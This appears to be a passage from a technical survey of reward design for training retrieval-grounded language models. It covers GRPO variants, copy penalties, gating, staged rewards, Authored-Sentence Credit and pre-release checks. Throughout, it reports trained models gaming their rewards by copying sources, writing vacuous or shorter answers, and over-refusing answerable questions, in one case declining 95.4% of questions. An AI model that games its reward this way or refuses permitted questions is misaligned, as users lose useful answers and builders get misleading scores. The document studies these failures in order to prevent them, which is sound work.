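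The method did well in their experiments, though none of these involved copying. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which Lambert reports as a remedy for GRPO's bias. Accuracy was 29.3%, and no outputs had the correct format. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that searches for documents as it reasons, a task close to grounded generation.

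Normalising each term separately can let a term dominate even when the answers barely differ on it. If three answers have a copy share of 0.10 and the fourth has 0.12, no reader would notice the difference, but the fourth gets −1.73 from the copying term. A threshold also helps here, because all four answers then get a penalty of zero.

### Making one reward depend on another

Lowering a term's weight can also fail because that term is easier to satisfy than the other. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. When they cut the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

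Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Adjusting the weight also had a more predictable effect after this change.

A similar rule for grounded answers could give a bonus of 0.05 to any answer with support of at least 0.91 and a copy share of at most 0.4. The scores of A to D would then be 0.90, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.96, so B ranks first. The rule doesn't discourage copying in groups where only heavily copied answers reach the required support, because no answer qualifies for the bonus and support alone sets the ranking.

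Dou and colleagues built a smoother gate for Baichuan-M3's health advice. They describe two ways a model could exploit the simplest approach, which is to subtract a multiple of the share of false claims from a score for medical quality. The model can become overcautious and write less, or it can dilute its errors with true but pointless claims. Adding 10 such claims to an answer with 2 false claims out of 10 lowers the error rate from 20% to 10% without correcting anything.

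Their answer to dilution is to group claims that mean the same and count each group once, with a weight. With $w_k$ for the weight of claim $k$, and $e_k$ equal to 1 if a search of medical sources refutes the claim or leaves it uncertain, the factual term is

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k e_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) Grouping should stop a model from gaining by repeating itself. The weights are less convincing, because different pointless sentences could still dilute the errors. A claim's weight is its highest similarity in meaning to any sentence of the answer. A short, pointless sentence yields a claim almost identical to itself, so that claim should get a weight near 1.

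The gate decides how much the factual term counts, given the task reward $R_{\text{task}}$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \sigma\!\left(10 \times \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.2}\right) R_{\text{fact}}$$

At a task reward of 0.75, the factual term has less than 1% of its full weight. It has half at 0.85 and over 99% at 0.95. This lets the model learn to give good advice before errors reduce its reward by much.

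| Model | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factual term | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

Errors fell by almost half, while the score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, fell by about one point. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced errors about as much but severely damaged the model's medical reasoning. That comparison changed the weighting of claims and the gate together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The error rates also come from a stricter version of the checking system that supplied the reward.

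As a side effect, the gate could let a model earn more by giving slightly worse advice when its answers contain many errors. If a fifth of the weighted claims are false, an answer with a task reward of 0.78 earns 0.77 in total, but one with a task reward of 0.90 earns only 0.72, because the gate has opened. Gating a copy penalty by support in the same way would also do little for A to D. All four have support of at least 0.90, where the gate is over 92% open, so a linear penalty would tip over much as before.

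### All or nothing

Another way to stop a model from collecting small gains is to give no partial credit. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). A judge model compares the whole answer with documents retrieved from the web, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

They trained Qwen3-8B, which answered from memory, and compared this reward with VeriScore. VeriScore is based on the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports.

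| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval uses a judge model to estimate how people would rate open-ended answers. Binary RAR left that score almost unchanged, while VeriScore reduced it by more than 12 points. In biographies, Binary RAR reduced the number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

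The ICML 2026 version of the paper, also titled *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, includes a proof that helps explain this. In theory, the method makes answers with errors less likely but leaves the relative probabilities of error-free answers unchanged. This follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, because all error-free answers have the same reward and so their probabilities are scaled by the same factor. If the pasted policy and the direct answer both pass, the reward does not favor the pasted one.

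Copying can still increase, because copied answers pass more often. Suppose a model starts by pasting half its answers and rewording the rest, and each answer has five sentences. At the acceptance rates Pham and colleagues measured on ASQA, and assuming errors are independent, a pasted answer has an 81% chance of containing no rejected sentence, and a reworded answer has a 44% chance. If training removed every failing answer and changed nothing else, the share of pasted answers would rise from 50% to 65% and stop there, whereas a reward that increases with the amount of copying has no such limit.

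The same arithmetic favours short answers. An answer with one reworded sentence passes 85% of the time, and an answer with ten passes only 19%. With a weak KL penalty ($\beta$ of 0.001), Chen and colleagues' model did learn to write very short, uninformative answers, and tripling $\beta$ prevented this. The right value seems to depend on the model, since they used 0.001 for their main 8-billion-parameter run and 0.003 for the 4-billion one. They also stopped training if any general ability dropped by more than 10%, which may have helped preserve those abilities.

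Rounding a score to 0 or 1 wasn't enough. When Chen and colleagues converted VeriScore to a yes or no with a cut-off of 0.5, the reward was still sensitive to style and the answers got worse. Rewarding the share of claims without contradictions led to correct but less relevant statements. Judging the answer as a whole seems to matter, as does giving no partial credit.

Grounded generation would need a stricter test than checking for contradictions. That check would accept an invented 30-day limit on exchanges, because the shop's policy gives no limit. It would also give full marks to a refusal. Chen and colleagues partly intended to reward refusals in their experiments, and after training the model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual question set. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

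A builder could combine a support reward of either 0 or 1 with a small penalty for copying above a threshold. When only some answers in a group pass the support check, the difference in reward would far outweigh the penalty. When all of them pass, only the penalty would separate their scores, but it could not push copying below the threshold.

### Adding the terms in stages

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, train for competing goals in separate stages. The first stage of their method, Ground-GRPO, uses only questions that the documents answer. A statement gets 0.5 points if it contains a known correct answer. It gains another 0.5 if its citation is correct and loses 0.5 if it is not, so a correct statement with a bad citation gets nothing. An answer can get up to 2 more points for its format, but one in the wrong format gets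 nothing for correctness or citations.

The second stage adds questions that the documents don't answer, along with a reward for refusing those. With $q$ for how closely the answer matches a standard refusal, from 0 to 1, the extra reward is

| | Refuses ($q$ above 0.85) | Doesn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Documents contain the answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Documents don't contain it | $q$ | 0 |

When the documents contain the answer, a refusal also forfeits the rewards for correctness and citations, so refusing everything doesn't pay.

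Sim and colleagues tested each stage alone and both together. These are the results for a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B on ExpertQA, which wasn't in the training data. The trust score averages measures of correct answers, appropriate refusals and good citations.

| Training | Questions answered | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 42.2 |
| First stage only | 99.4% | 37.8 |
| Second stage only | 80.8% | 44.5 |
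| Both stages | 52.7% | 52.6 |

After the first stage alone, the model answered almost every question, because that stage did not reward it for declining to answer. Across three models and three other sets of questions, using both stages raised the trust score by an average of 6.8% over using the second stage alone. But a strict reward can also make a model overcautious. Some models that had already been trained on GPT-4's answers gave less complete answers after Ground-GRPO, and Sim and colleagues suspect that these models included only the one or two answers they had high confidence in.

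When rewards are applied in separate stages, the active one can dominate its stage, so the order matters. If a builder trained on support first and added a copy penalty later, the model might by then copy in every sampled answer. In a group of eight fully copied answers, GRPO would have no less-copied answer to reinforce. Including the copying term from the beginning would be safer, as would ending the first stage before the copy share has risen much.

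The weights can also change gradually. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward for the correct answer that grew from ±3 to ±7 during training. If the documents lacked the answer, the correct response was to refuse. Another term compared the relevance of the model's reasoning with that of the documents:

$$\text{relevance(reasoning)} - \max_d\ \text{relevance}(d)$$

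Reasoning that just repeats the most relevant document scores zero, so this term should also discourage copying the whole document. A model could still get around it by copying only that document's most relevant sentence.

| Model | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Wrong refusals with irrelevant documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.7% | 9.9% | 17.0% |
| Trained without the relevance term | 94.6% | 35.9% | 46.9% |
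| Trained with it | 90.3% | 28.2% | 36.3% |

By the end of training, the correctness term gave right answers 14 points more than wrong ones, while most of the other terms were worth about one or two points. Refusing was presumably an easy way to earn the correctness reward. The relevance term limited this, but the model still refused answerable questions about two to three times as often as before training.

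### Adjusting the weight automatically

Instead of choosing a weight, a builder can choose a limit and let the training program find the weight. The aim is then to maximise support while keeping the average copy share $\bar{c}$ at or below, say, 0.4. The reward is

$$\text{support} - \lambda\,(c - 0.4)$$

and after each batch the program updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{c} - 0.4)\right)$$

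$\lambda$ rises when the answers copy more than the limit on average and falls when they copy less. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. Liu and colleagues mention a related method, Safe RLHF, which adjusts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness during training.

Unlike a fixed weight, the multiplier can follow the gap as it changes. At any given moment, though, the penalty is still linear. Subtracting 0.4 changes every answer in a group by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the advantages. In the four-answer group, training would push toward D while $\lambda$ was below 0.1 and toward A once it passed 0.1. GRPO would push at full strength in either direction, so the model could swing back and forth.

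The limit also applies only to the average. A model that gives half its answers in the style of A and half in the style of D has an average copy share of 0.4, so it meets the limit without writing any answers like B or C. Limiting the average excess over 0.4 would prevent this, because answers like A could no longer offset answers like D. The copying term can still take over if the limit is impossible to meet, for example because many users ask for the exact wording of a policy. The multiplier then keeps growing until support hardly matters, so it needs a maximum.

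### Why a copy penalty can't be neutral

Researchers call a bonus or penalty added to a main reward a shaping term. One kind is guaranteed not to change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this holds for any term of the form

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and the potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. When a model writes an answer, the state is the prompt plus the text so far.

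Suppose the potential is minus the number of copied words so far, with no discount ($\gamma = 1$). The model loses a point for each word it copies. When the answer ends, the potential has to return to zero, so the model gets all the points back. The pasted refund policy loses 16 points and regains 16 at the end, so the term adds up to zero, as it does for every other answer. Such a term can give the model earlier feedback on how an answer is going, but it can't make the direct answer score higher than the pasted one if the pasted one has the higher main reward.

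A copy penalty has to do that, so it can't have this guarantee. Under the formula for the best policy, subtracting $\lambda c$ from the reward multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{-\lambda c/\beta}$ before rescaling. With the values that Pham and colleagues used for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.071 for $\lambda$ and 0.04 for $\beta$, this cuts the odds of a fully copied answer against an uncopied one by a factor of almost six. The uncopied answers that become more likely include empty ones. Before training with any of these rewards, a builder can use it to score a few hundred sampled answers and read the highest-scoring ones.

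## Scoring sentences instead of whole answers

A whole-answer reward gives one score to an answer even when its sentences differ in quality. Suppose a model generates this reply to the headphone customer: "You have opened the headphones. Opened items are exchanged for store credit only. So we can't refund them." The first sentence tells the customer nothing useful, the second comes straight from the policy, and only the third applies the policy in the model's own words. A support checker would probably accept all three, so the answer would get the full reward. If the other sampled answers get less, GRPO makes all three sentences more likely.

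*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this is unavoidable when only the finished answer earns a reward, because every token in the answer has the same advantage. The advantage separates better answers from worse ones but doesn't identify which words made the difference.

### How often credit goes to the wrong sentence

Pham and colleagues give an example with two answers. The first has three supported sentences, one of them copied. The second has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence. The answers receive rewards of 1 and 0.67, so in a group of two their advantages are +1 and −1. Training then makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two supported sentences less likely.

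To see how common this is, they took about 150,000 sentences written by four untrained models and worked out whether GRPO would push each one's probability up or down. GRPO doesn't push a sentence either way if its answer's reward equals the group's mean.

| Kind of sentence | Not moved | Pushed up, among those that move |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 49.6% | 72.0% |
| Vacuous | 30.5% | 58.8% |
| Authored, supported and not vacuous | 33.6% | 75.5% |
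| Authored and unsupported | 4.6% | 20.7% |

GRPO makes most unsupported sentences less likely. But it reinforces copied sentences almost as often as good authored ones, and it reinforces more than half of the vacuous sentences whose probability it changes.

Penalizing a whole answer for a hallucination also penalizes mostly words that were not hallucinated. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to financial questions from Qwen3-8B and found that hallucinated tokens made up only 2.77% of an answer on average. Yet 94.7% of the groups of eight answers included at least one answer with a hallucination.

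Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, express the problem as a formula. If an answer's reward is the sum of its parts' rewards $r_k$, the update for part $t$ has the weight

$$r_t + \sum_{k \neq t} r_k$$

The second term comes entirely from the rest of the answer. In a ten-part answer whose parts vary equally and independently, it accounts for nine tenths of the variance. If the parts don't affect one another, this noise averages out over enough samples, so whole-answer training can still work, but more slowly. Chen and colleagues' yes-or-no reward, for example, gave each answer a single score and still reduced false claims.

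Reducing noise won't by itself stop copied sentences from becoming more common, because the checker accepts them and would still accept them if it scored each sentence separately. A builder therefore has to change which sentences earn credit as well as how training distributes it.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

The method that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), makes both changes. It gives each sentence $s$ a credit $r_s$ by multiplying the results of three tests:

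$$r_s = [\,c(s) < 0.5\,] \times [\,g(s,q) < 0.5\,] \times \phi(g(s,P))$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first is the copy test, where $c(s)$ is the sentence's copy share. The second is the vacuity test, which gives the checker $g$ only the question $q$. The third is the support test, which gives it the passages $P$ and converts its probability $p$ into a graded credit:

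$$\phi(p) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

A sentence gets no credit if the checker gives it a probability of 0.5 or lower, and full credit at a probability of 1. Between those points, credit rises fastest just above 0.5, where the slope is twice as steep as it is near 1. A yes-or-no credit would give a sentence just above 0.5 the same score as one near 1.

ASC then compares each sentence with every sentence in all the answers sampled for the question. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all those credits, the sentence's advantage is

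$$a_s = \frac{r_s - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in the sentence gets this advantage. The token that ends the answer gets zero, so ASC neither rewards nor punishes stopping directly.

Suppose the answers sampled for the headphone customer contain just four sentences between them. The probabilities below are invented.

| Sentence | Checker's probability, given the policy | Test it fails | Credit | Advantage |
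|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Opened items are exchanged for store credit only." | 0.99 | Copy | 0 | −0.80 |
| "You have opened the headphones." | 0.95 | Vacuity | 0 | −0.80 |
| "Since the headphones are open, we can't refund them." | 0.90 | None | 0.85 | +1.65 |
| "You can choose something else from the shop instead." | 0.60 | None | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The credit for the third sentence is 1 − (−0.105/−0.693), or 0.85. The four credits average 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.35, which gives the advantages in the last column. Under a plain support test at the same threshold, all four sentences would score 1, so the model would learn nothing from them.

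A sentence that fails a test always has the lowest credit in its group. Pham and colleagues prove that its advantage is therefore negative if any sentence in the group earns credit, and zero otherwise. This means ASC never directly reinforces a copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence, wherever it appears.

The reverse isn't guaranteed, because a supported sentence can still get a negative advantage. The fourth sentence's advantage here is slightly negative. If the group had contained one more copied sentence, the mean would have been lower and the fourth sentence's advantage would have been +0.12.

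ASC also removes an incentive to write shorter answers. Deleting an unsupported sentence raises the score of every remaining sentence under the support reward, but under ASC those sentences keep their credits, and the deletion affects them only through the group's mean and spread.

### Why multiplication needs no penalty weight

When a builder subtracts a copy penalty, its weight determines how much copying lowers a sentence's score. At a weight of 0.071, the copied sentence in the table would score about 0.92, still above the best authored sentence at 0.90. A higher weight would put the copied sentence below the authored one, but the vacuous sentence would still score highest, at 0.95.

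With multiplication, the builder doesn't have to set a penalty for copying, or estimate the gap in support between copied and authored text to do so. A copied sentence has a factor of zero, so it scores zero however well the sources support it. Vacuous sentences also score zero, so replacing copied sentences with vacuous ones doesn't raise the score.

Most refusals probably also score zero. When the copy penalty made Qwen3.5-9B decline 95.4% of ELI5 questions, 95.2% of its supported authored sentences were vacuous. This suggests that the vacuity test catches the usual wording of a refusal.

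The builder still has to choose thresholds, such as the 0.5 in each test, and may choose badly. Moving a threshold changes which sentences pass, but it doesn't let stronger support make up for more copying.

### Results on four models

Pham and colleagues trained the same four Qwen and Llama models with ASC and tested them on the same five sets of questions, which makes 20 combinations. They compared ASC with the KL and copy penalties and with a "sentence reward", which gives each sentence 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. The sentence reward compares sentences as ASC does but has no copy or vacuity test. All the methods, including ASC, used a KL penalty with $\beta$ at 0.04.

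ASC lowered the error rate of authored sentences in all 20 combinations, by a median of 38%, as measured by a judge model that wasn't used in training. It also raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer by a median of 46%, according to a checker that wasn't used in training either.

| Training | Authored sentences with errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Vacuous | Refusals |
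|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 1.6 | 34.0% | 24.6% | 4.8% |
| KL penalty | 9.0% | 1.4 | 35.1% | 33.0% | 18.6% |
| Copy penalty | 9.1% | 1.5 | 15.1% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
| Sentence reward | 8.3% | 1.6 | 39.0% | 22.0% | 5.5% |
| ASC | 8.8% | 2.3 | 23.9% | 13.5% | 1.1% |

On error rate alone, the sentence reward does better than ASC, with a lower average and a lower rate on three of the four models. But it also made every model copy more on every set of questions. If a model copies the harder claims, only easier ones are left in its authored sentences, so their error rate can fall without the model getting any better at writing them.

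How much to discount such results is a matter of judgment. Pham and colleagues disqualify any result they count as a shortcut, such as one where copying rises by more than 3 percentage points. By that rule, ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. With a limit of 10 points, it has the lowest in only 8, mainly because the rule no longer disqualifies the sentence reward.

A comparison without a cut-off is more convincing. In 19 of the 20 combinations, no other method has both a lower error rate than ASC and at least as many supported authored sentences. The exception is the copy penalty with Llama-3.2-3B on ASQA, where the answers are about half as long.

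The number of unsupported authored sentences per answer fell in 16 combinations and didn't rise significantly in any, even though the models wrote more sentences. The share of authored sentences that were unsupported fell by a statistically significant amount in 14. The largest drop was for Llama-3.2-3B on ExpertQA, from 40.5% to 25.0%, which still leaves one authored sentence in four unsupported.

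The gain in useful information is smaller than the 46% figure because some of the additional authored sentences must replace ones that the model used to copy. Where reference answers were available, ASC's answers covered 46.8% of the key points, compared with 45.0% for the untrained models, and exact match on ASQA changed by no more than a point.

The same judge model compared whole answers and rated ASC's about equal to the untrained models', with a win rate of 51.0% when ties count as half. ASC won 56.4% of comparisons with the KL penalty, 64.6% with the copy penalty and 51.5% with the sentence reward. Adjusting for length lowers these last three figures to 50.1%, 54.5% and 49.2%. The adjustment is probably too harsh, since it also removes credit for the extra supported content. The judge's rubric covers content rather than style, so these results can't show whether the answers sound more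 natural.

### Removing one part at a time

Pham and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-9B with one part of ASC changed at a time to find out what each part contributes. The figures are averages over the five sets of questions.

| Version | Authored sentences with errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| No copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% |
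| No vacuity test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
| Yes-or-no credit instead of graded | 3.5% | 3.0 | 20.9% | 12.8% |
| Whole-answer advantage | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% |

Without the copy test, copying rose above the untrained model's 28.1%. The error rate fell slightly, again perhaps because the model copied the hard parts. Without the vacuity test, vacuous sentences became more common and the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%, though it fell slightly on RAGTruth and ClapNQ.

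The last version keeps ASC's credits but adds them up and gives every token of the answer the same advantage. Copying still fell below the untrained model's level, whereas it rose with the sentence reward, which compares individual sentences but lacks the tests. What earns credit therefore seems to matter more for preventing copying than whether training scores sentences or whole answers. Comparing sentences mainly makes them more reliable. In a separate analysis of sampled answers, sentence-level advantages correlated at 0.21 with a second checker's verdicts, compared with 0.07 for whole-answer advantages based on the same credits.

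Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Two training runs of full ASC on this model had error rates of 4.5% and 3.4% on ASQA, and most of the altered versions had only one run.

### Earlier rewards for sentences

Researchers scored sentences separately before GRPO existed. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people mark errors in answers written from passages, and used these marks to train three reward models. The first scores the relevance of each clause, the second the factual accuracy of each sentence, and the third the completeness of the whole answer. They used PPO to train T5-large, a small model by today's standards, weighting the three rewards 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

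In 30.5% of cases, people preferred its answers to those of a model trained on overall preferences. They preferred the other model's answers in 24.5%, and the rest were ties. However, the three rewards conflicted. Without the relevance reward, answers became about three quarters longer and copied a lot from the passages. When the factual reward was removed instead, answers were direct but contained much more invented material.

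The balance also depended on the weights. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average length from 110 to 75 and the share of sentences that passed the factual check from 86% to 76%. Many of the factual reward model's mistakes were on heavily reworded sentences, so sentence-level scoring hadn't solved the problem that checkers handle copied wording better than rewording.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to citations in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*. Each sentence gains 0.2 if its cited passages support it and loses 0.2 if they don't. Each citation is scored in the same way for relevance, and the whole answer for correctness. They compared this with combining the same scores into a single reward at the end.

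With reinforcement learning alone, separate scores helped only a little. On ASQA, citation precision was 72.4% with separate scores and 70.1% with a single score, and on ELI5, citation recall was about the same. The gap grew when the researchers first trained the model on answers it had built sentence by sentence, keeping the best-scoring continuations at each step. With both kinds of training, citation precision on ELI5 was 60.2% with separate scores and 50.6% with a single score.

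Huang and colleagues noticed that answers became more extractive after training, but they didn't measure copying. Their reward didn't discourage copying, since a copied sentence with the right citation received the full score. The sentence reward that Pham and colleagues tested also doesn't discourage copying, and it led to the same behaviour.

### Tokens and paragraphs

Training can also score units smaller than a sentence. Li and colleagues locate the exact tokens that make a claim false, such as a wrong number, and give each an advantage of −1. If an answer contains $N^-$ such tokens and $N^+$ tokens from supported claims, each supported token gets an advantage of $N^-/N^+$. With 2 wrong tokens and 20 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.1, so the advantages sum to zero. If an answer has no errors, its supported tokens get an advantage of zero, so the method neither reinforces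 nor discourages it.

On RAGTruth, 98.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers were free of hallucinations after this training, compared with 92.0% when GRPO rewarded the share of correct claims. When every supported token got +1 instead, only 72.2% of answers were free of hallucinations, although the answers kept more information.

The method doesn't distinguish tokens the model copied from tokens it wrote itself. The pasted refund policy contains no errors, so training wouldn't make it more or less likely. But if an answer pasted the policy and then invented a deadline, training would make the pasted words slightly more likely.

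Xu and colleagues score paragraphs of long reports. They sample eight versions of a paragraph after the same preceding text and compare them with each other, whereas ASC compares an answer's opening sentence with the closing sentences of other answers. Comparing versions that follow the same text is fairer when some parts of an answer are harder to write than others, but the model has to generate each group of alternatives separately.

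Sentences also depend on each other. For example, "So we can't refund them" needs the sentence before it, but scoring each sentence separately gives the earlier one no credit for setting up the later one. In *SD-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write long texts about images, combining segment and whole-answer advantages worked better than using either alone when the segments were closely connected.

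### What the three tests miss

The copy test checks only for matching words, so a close paraphrase such as "Opened items are swapped for store credit only" could earn almost full credit. Models trained with ASC didn't exploit this much. They wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained models in 17 of the 20 combinations, and a smaller proportion of their authored sentences had a copy share just below the threshold. ASC reduced pasting, but the models' authored sentences resembled the passages as closely as before training, with a median similarity of 0.42 in both cases.

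It also inherits the checker's mistakes and its preference for close paraphrases, which the graded credit may strengthen. Wrongly rejecting supported text may do more harm than missing hallucinations. Li and colleagues tested this by corrupting their own token labels. Their combined score for faithfulness and information fell from 53.6 to 48.7 when they ignored a fifth of the hallucinated tokens, and to 33.2 when they marked a fifth of the supported tokens as hallucinated. When Pham and colleagues measured errors using judges and checkers that hadn't supplied the reward, they found fewer errors, and blind human ratings showed the same.

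None of the tests checks whether a sentence answers the question. When someone asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, a model trained with ASC explained the tax rules and then added that jackpot winners can choose between a single payment and 30 annual ones. The passage supports the added sentence, but that sentence has nothing to do with tax. The formula could include relevance as a fourth factor, though a builder would first have to check how reliably a model can judge it.

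The same gap causes a problem when the passages don't contain an answer. ASC gives no credit for declining, and models trained with it answered most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly refused. Only 5.5% of their authored sentences on those questions were unsupported, so they mostly wrote accurate sentences that didn't answer the question. The judge usually preferred the refusals, and ASC's answers got 32.3% of the wins. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals, which could work like the second stage of Ground-GRPO.

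The shop would need further changes. The support test uses the policy but not the question, so a strict checker might reject "Since you've opened the headphones, we can't refund them" because the policy doesn't mention this customer. "No, sorry." on its own contains nothing to verify. A builder could use both the question and the policy in the support test, use only the question in the vacuity test, and join "No" to the sentence that explains it.

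Useful quotation also gets no credit. "Our policy says, 'Opened items are exchanged for store credit only'" has a copy share of 0.73, so ASC would discourage quoting the exact clause that the customer may need in a dispute. The quotation passes if the model works it into a longer sentence, such as "Since you've opened the headphones, we can't refund them, because 'opened items are exchanged for store credit only,'" which has a copy share of 0.44. Alternatively, software could add the clause after the model has written its answer.

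ASC takes little compute to try. It needs only one extra call to the checker for each authored sentence, and training a 9-billion-parameter model took about three and a half hours on eight high-end graphics processors. No one has tested it on a larger model. Larger models may invent less to begin with, which would leave less to gain, and they may also learn ways around the three tests that these models didn't.

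## Testing a trained system before release

A high reward doesn't show that a trained model is ready for customers, since some of the runs with the highest rewards produced the worst answers. Before release, a builder should run the trained model and the one it started from on the same questions and passages, and check what changed besides the reward.

### The shortcut panel

This check can use the limits from Pham and colleagues' shortcut rule. Copy share, vacuous share and refusals may each rise by at most 3 percentage points, and length must stay at or above 85% of the original. The table applies the rule to Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA after training with a support reward and a KL penalty.

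| Measure | Before | After | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1% | 92.3% | None | |
| Copy share | 38.8% | 39.2% | At most 41.8% | Yes |
| Vacuous share | 21.5% | 28.5% | At most 24.5% | No |
| Refusals | 6.1% | 14.7% | At most 9.1% | No |
| Words per answer | 73.5 | 60.0 | At least 62.5 | No |
| Exact match | 45.5% | 41.8% | None | |

This run would look successful to someone who watched only the reward and the copy share. The rule sets no threshold for correct answers, so a builder should add one and test the system against it on a few hundred questions with known short answers.

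The 3-point margin is a judgment call. Pham and colleagues had 60 results for three methods other than ASC, across four models and five sets of questions. The rule flagged 59 of them at a margin of 1 point, 55 at 3 points and 29 at 10 points. It flagged none of ASC's results at any of these margins.

A small test set can also trigger the rule by chance. With 300 questions, a rise in refusals from 5% to 8% is only nine more refusals. A bootstrap estimates how much the difference depends on the choice of questions. A program draws 300 questions at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference between the two models. It does this 1,000 times. If the middle 95% of the results excludes zero, the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference. Randomness in training still might, and the only way to check is to train again with a different random seed.

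The panel needs a separate row of results for each kind of question. With the KL penalty, the two Qwen models declined to answer 44% to 76% of the questions in ELI5 and ExpertQA, but at most 28% in the other three sets. A test of mostly easy factual questions would have missed the highest refusal rates.

The panel is also worth filling in several times during training. Under GRPO alone, answer length had already collapsed a quarter of the way through, so an early check would have saved most of the run's compute. Refusals under the copy penalty reached 69.3% three quarters of the way through and ended at 64.5%, so a builder who looked only at the last two checks might have thought the problem was going away.

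### Checkers and questions that training never used

A model in training learns to write what its support checker accepts, including what the checker accepts by mistake, so the final test needs other checkers. Pham and colleagues used one MiniCheck model for the reward and tested with a smaller MiniCheck, an unrelated checker called AlignScore, and a judge model from a different family. The smaller MiniCheck accepted more of ASC's authored sentences than of the starting models' in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and AlignScore did in 19. The AlignScore result is probably better evidence, because the two MiniCheck models may make the same mistakes.

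However, a new checker can't detect every shortcut. After GRPO alone, the smaller MiniCheck accepted 96.1% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences, up from 82.5%, but four in five answers no longer contained any authored sentences. Reports therefore have to give the number of supported authored sentences per answer next to the percentage.

The test questions should also be new. Pham and colleagues added ExpertQA only after every training run had finished, so they couldn't have tuned anything to it. They also finalised the judge's instructions before it judged any trained model's answers. A builder who rewrites the instructions after seeing the results can easily end up favouring the model they hoped would win.

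### When the passages have no answer

Some test questions should have no answer in the retrieved passages. For example, a customer might ask a shop how long they have to exchange opened headphones when the shop's policy gives no deadline for exchanges. The test should count a reply as correct if it states that the policy gives no deadline. A builder can make more such questions by removing the passages that answer ordinary ones.

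A test of refusals needs to measure both the share that are justified and the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines. ASC does well on justified refusals. According to the judge model, the passages lacked the answer in 88.8% of ASC's refusals, compared with 85.4% for the starting models. But ASC declines too few unanswerable questions, and the shortcut rule does not catch this because it flags only a rise in refusals.

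Human annotators should label which questions are answerable, at least in the final test. When Pham and colleagues had two judge models label the same 300 questions, the models agreed on only 84%. Partial answers need their own label, because a program that counts refusals may classify them as either answers or refusals. For example, "You can exchange them for store credit, but the policy doesn't give a deadline" answers one part of the question and declines another.

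### A public benchmark that rejects non-answers

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, tests whether models can answer requests about a document without adding anything. It has 1,719 examples, 859 of them private so that developers can't train on them. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields such as finance, medicine and law.

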